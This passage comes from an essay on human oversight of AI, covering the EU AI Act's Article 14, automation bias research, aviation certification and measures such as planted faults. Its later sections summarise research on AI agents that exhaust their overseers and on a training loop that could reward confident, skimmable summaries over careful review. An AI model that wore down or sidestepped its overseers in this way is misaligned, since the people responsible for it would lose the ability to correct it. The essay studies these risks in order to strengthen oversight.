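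- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

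Point (a) comes closest to describing a passive monitoring job. A provider could satisfy it with a dashboard that someone watches all day or with a tool that brings unusual cases to an expert. The tool would suit people much better.

Point (b) requires only awareness, which is probably not enough. In Skitka's study, students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives but missed as many unannounced events as the other students. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They also argue that the law's focus on providers neglects causes in the workplace. For example, a provider can warn a benefits officer about automation bias, but the employer decides how many cases the officer must close in a day.

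Points (d) and (e) give the overseer authority, but it is useful only if the overseer notices a problem in time. Stopping is also not always safe, since an aircraft can't halt in mid-air. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, which can act faster than people can follow and take irreversible steps.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though these are some of the settings in which a false match could do the most harm.

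Having two people verify each match gives them an active task, because each must compare two faces and reach a decision. The value of this check depends on how independently they work. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each verifier confirms 30% of the wrong matches and 95% of the correct ones. One verifier would let through 30 wrong matches and reject 45 of the 900 correct ones. Requiring two independent verifiers to agree would let through only nine wrong matches, but would reject about 88 correct ones.

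A second verifier who always agreed with the first would add nothing. In Skitka's research, pairs of students did no better than students working alone.

The requirement for competence matters too, because experience with a system can be a poor guide to who can check it. White and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), tested people on lists of possible matches from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better, but specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

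### Dates, guidance and proof

The EU AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

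One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

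The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the guidelines. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each output.

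It is also unclear how anyone would prove a breach. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing automation bias requires knowing the right answer, which for many decisions is difficult or impossible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments with real overseers. Checklists are cheap but may not reveal whether oversight works. For example, they can confirm that staff received a warning about automation bias, but not whether staff still follow wrong advice. Experiments can test this, but they are expensive and specific to one setting.

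### Ben Green's objection

Some critics think laws like this do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors. The research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. Green also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a human has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human.

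An agency can avoid rules that restrict only "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The Commission's draft guidelines close that loophole for high-risk systems, but they don't resolve Green's broader objection, because a provider could still formally meet Article 14 with overseers who catch very few errors.

Green wants to move the burden of proof to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

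Overseers do sometimes succeed. Staff at the US child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow risk scores when the scores were wrong. This is the kind of evidence Green asks agencies to produce, so it supports oversight at that hotline but not a general rule.

A better reply is that if an agency rejects an algorithm because its overseers add little, officials will make the decisions unaided, and they make mistakes too. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, so an algorithm with weak oversight could still be an improvement. Green can answer that the agency should then defend the algorithm on its own accuracy, without counting on the overseer to correct it.

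Others reply that oversight fails because employers set it up badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that effective overseers need four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. An employer's shifts, quotas and rewards largely determine the other two.

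People can also do useful work besides catching errors, such as hearing an appeal or explaining a refusal. These tasks are active and don't depend on vigilance, so a law could require them without relying on the same official to notice a rare fault. None of these replies removes the need for Green's evidence where safety depends on someone noticing a fault.

### How European aviation classifies AI

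EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts, according to the role they leave to the person.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
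| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person if needed | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Level 1 follows the stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues described, from acquiring information to deciding. At level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the AI helps the person reach their goal under a fixed division of tasks. At level 2B, called collaboration, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal and adjust who does what as they go, so each needs information about the other's assessment of the situation.

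At level 2, the pilot can become a passive monitor, especially if the AI does most of the work. At level 3A, the person does not have to watch constantly because the system raises an alert. But Fitts and colleagues doubted that an alarm could prepare someone to take over, and the Air France 447 crew had an alert when their autopilot disconnected. A regulator approving a level 3A system would need evidence about the minute after the alert, when the person is still working out what is happening.

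In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, with general requirements for trustworthy machine learning at levels 1 and 2. It took comments until February 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation. Developers demonstrated AI systems for cockpits, safety work and certification at an event in Cologne.

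### Testing the crew and the machine together

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under EU aviation law. Aviation already had a stricter way of checking whether people can work with a machine.

CS 25.1302, a European certification rule for large aeroplanes, requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use the cockpit equipment for their tasks. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene in a way suited to the task, and help them manage errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect. Manufacturers often demonstrate this with pilots in simulators and test aircraft before the regulator approves the design.

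For most of the uses that the AI Act lists individually, providers assess their own compliance. Article 14 does not explicitly require them to test representative overseers by introducing faults into the system and counting how many they catch. Such a test would have revealed the difference between the passport officers and the facial examiners before anyone relied on either group.

The value of such tests depends on which faults they include. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the 737 MAX's software pushed the nose down, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would also set off several other warnings. The pilots in the tests therefore faced an easier problem than the crews who crashed. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with obvious AI errors would make the same mistake.

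### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people commit to an answer before the computer gives its own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two similar ones, which made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates. They followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they still followed it sometimes. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might reject them.

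Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may make them reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered alone first, and they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

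A person who decides before seeing the computer's answer does the whole task instead of passively monitoring. This also keeps them in practice and leaves a record of their initial judgement. But the employer saves little or no labour, so the design is better suited to a cancer diagnosis than to thousands of routine approvals.

### Explanations

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions interpretation tools, and many developers offer explanations of an AI's output. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation, which gives people a reason to accept it.

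Cecil and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on choosing job candidates, with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Wrong advice consistently reduced performance, and explaining the advice with heat maps or charts made little difference.

Explanations did help in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which people used an AI's advice to solve mazes. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. People can check a highlighted route through a maze at a glance, whereas a heat map shows which parts of the input influenced the software's answer but not whether the answer was right. For the fuel leak on the invented ocean flight, the useful explanation would have been the expected and measured fuel totals side by side.

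### Planted faults

People miss more faults when faults are rare. Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had participants look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security agencies insert artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch.

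Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that rarity mostly changes how much evidence people need before they report something, and has less effect on their ability to see it. Planting faults should therefore lead people to catch more real faults but also to raise more false alarms. The group also found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on every answer, improved detection when targets became rare again. An employer could use such bursts without inserting false cases into live work, where someone might act on one by mistake.

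Planted faults regularly give the overseer something to find, but they don't turn monitoring into the active work that the 1951 report recommended. They also measure only how well the overseer detects the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

### Workload limits and work without the aid

Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computerised reminders sent to 112 US primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. This suggests that sending fewer reminders would make clinicians pay more attention to each. But the study was observational, and complicated patients may have both triggered more reminders and left clinicians less time to read them.

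US law allows technicians who check cervical smears for cancer to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and it requires laboratories to have someone re-examine at least 10% of the slides judged normal. Re-examination gives missed cancers some chance of being found. An employer who only capped the number of AI outputs per reviewer would still not know how many errors the reviewers missed.

In the workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or making sure borderline students got a fair grade. The groups then sketched interfaces on paper, so the workshops show what overseers want but not whether those interfaces would help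 them catch more errors.

The most direct experimental evidence for scheduling work without the aid is still the 1996 study in which ten minutes of manual monitoring improved later detection. In medicine, if software helps endoscopists find more growths, patients examined on an unaided day could lose that benefit. Practice on recorded cases avoids this problem, and Gan and Gan cite a review that found simulation with deliberate practice better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Nobody has yet shown how much of either kind of practice would preserve an overseer's skill over several years.

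### Oversight in layers

Three works from 2026 try to turn such measures into a general design. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues separate the AI's task from the work of overseeing it and divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers or safety officers look at results across many cases and may retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts.

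In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, can detect the relevant signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. To intervene, overseers need the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances.

The main advantage of this is that people are no longer expected to catch some of the errors they have no chance of seeing. A clinician looking at one patient could not have noticed the bias in the program that measured illness by past spending, but an analyst comparing thousands of patients could. The analyst's work is also active, because the analyst investigates a question instead of waiting for a fault.

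Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps designers spot problems on paper, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

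### Agents that wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reports faster than a user can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users grow tired and approve its requests without paying attention. They also get less practice at the task itself, so they become worse at judging the agent's work.

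Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may train and evaluate agents partly on user approval. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. This could happen without developers intending it if they counted approval as a sign of good work even when users had stopped checking.

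The strength of the evidence varies across the parts of this argument. In interviews, developers describe shortcuts such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Other studies show that people prefer AI models that flatter them. But much of the evidence on declining ability comes from people's own reports or from other tasks, such as writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential and cite no study that follows it from tired overseers to a retrained agent.

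They propose many remedies, including deciding first, planted errors, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They would also have developers group an agent's actions into complete units for review and ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement. This reduces the amount of monitoring and resembles Billings's advice to keep pilots involved without inventing chores for them.

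Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that reading explanations takes the same attention that long sessions exhaust. Both replies are plausible, but they give more reason to try the remedies than to believe the remedies work. The package has not been tested in a trial, and the authors acknowledge that monitoring employees' review habits is a form of surveillance.

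### Keeping a reserve of human skill

Gan and Gan ask how much skill an organisation needs to have available when an automatic checker fails. In their model, a better checker leads a cost-conscious organisation to keep less human skill. The model also shows that a promise to retrain is not enough, because skill keeps falling until the training takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help. If they start with the required skill, set at 1, they will have fallen to 0.73 by the fourth decision. To stay at or above 1 until the training helps, they need to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37.

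Suppose the organisation in the model must keep its staff able to catch at least half of errors without the checker. This rule does not raise costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises costs by about 15%. A cheaper emergency measure is to accept more false alarms. If reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker catches 50.6% of errors when the checker fails, up from 21.5%. This only helps if someone has time to deal with the extra flags.

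These figures are illustrations, but Gan and Gan also describe how to measure the real ones. An employer gives reviewers cases with known answers, some with planted errors, and counts hits (errors caught) and false alarms. The reviewers' sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors and flag 5% of sound work have a *d′* of 1.645. If they catch 91.1% with the checker's help, at the same false alarm rate, their *d′* is 2.993.

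In the model, the squared *d′* values of independent sources of evidence add together. The square rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. The employer can then score the checker alone on the same cases. If its squared *d′* is also 6.25, the reviewers are making full use of it. If it is 10, the checker is contributing less than its full value, either because it and the reviewers rely on overlapping evidence or because the reviewers defer to it when they shouldn't.

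This gives regulators a way, missing from Article 14, to measure the possible effects of automation bias without having to determine what anyone was thinking. It can't separate bias from overlap, and it works only where someone can establish the right answers. It also needs many cases. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of *d′* in this example is about 0.25, so a single test could miss a gradual loss of skill.

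The link between better checkers and fading skill has not been proven. The declines in performance among Polish endoscopists are consistent with it but could have other causes. Gan and Gan propose following reviewers over time, recording how much they practise and testing them repeatedly with and without the checker.

### Machines that check people and machines

Fitts and colleagues wanted machines to monitor people, but the machines of 1951 could only enforce exactly stated rules. AI models can now review code, reports and other agents' plans against much looser standards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automatic checks before human review, and "guardian agents" that watch for signs that a reviewer is no longer paying attention. Such signs include review times that stay short as the work gets more complex, and a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

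Automatic checking could take over most of the passive monitoring that people do badly. People would then investigate flagged cases, settle disagreements between the checker and the agent, and decide what the system should be allowed to do. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system, which leaves room for this approach, but it still requires that people can oversee the system.

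A checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors, much as a passing test means little when the agent wrote the test. Monitoring human reviewers can also change how they behave. A reviewer who knows that the employer records review times can leave a case open without reading it, so planting errors is a better way to test reviewers than timing them.

Billings warned that adding an alarm to catch another alarm's failure can lead to an endless chain of alarms. Gan and Gan's tests could end the chain without requiring anyone to watch the last checker all day. The employer regularly gives the checker new cases from current work, with answers that people have worked out independently, and checks whether its score has fallen. Software can run the test on a schedule, but experts have to supply the answers, which gives them a reason to keep doing the work themselves.
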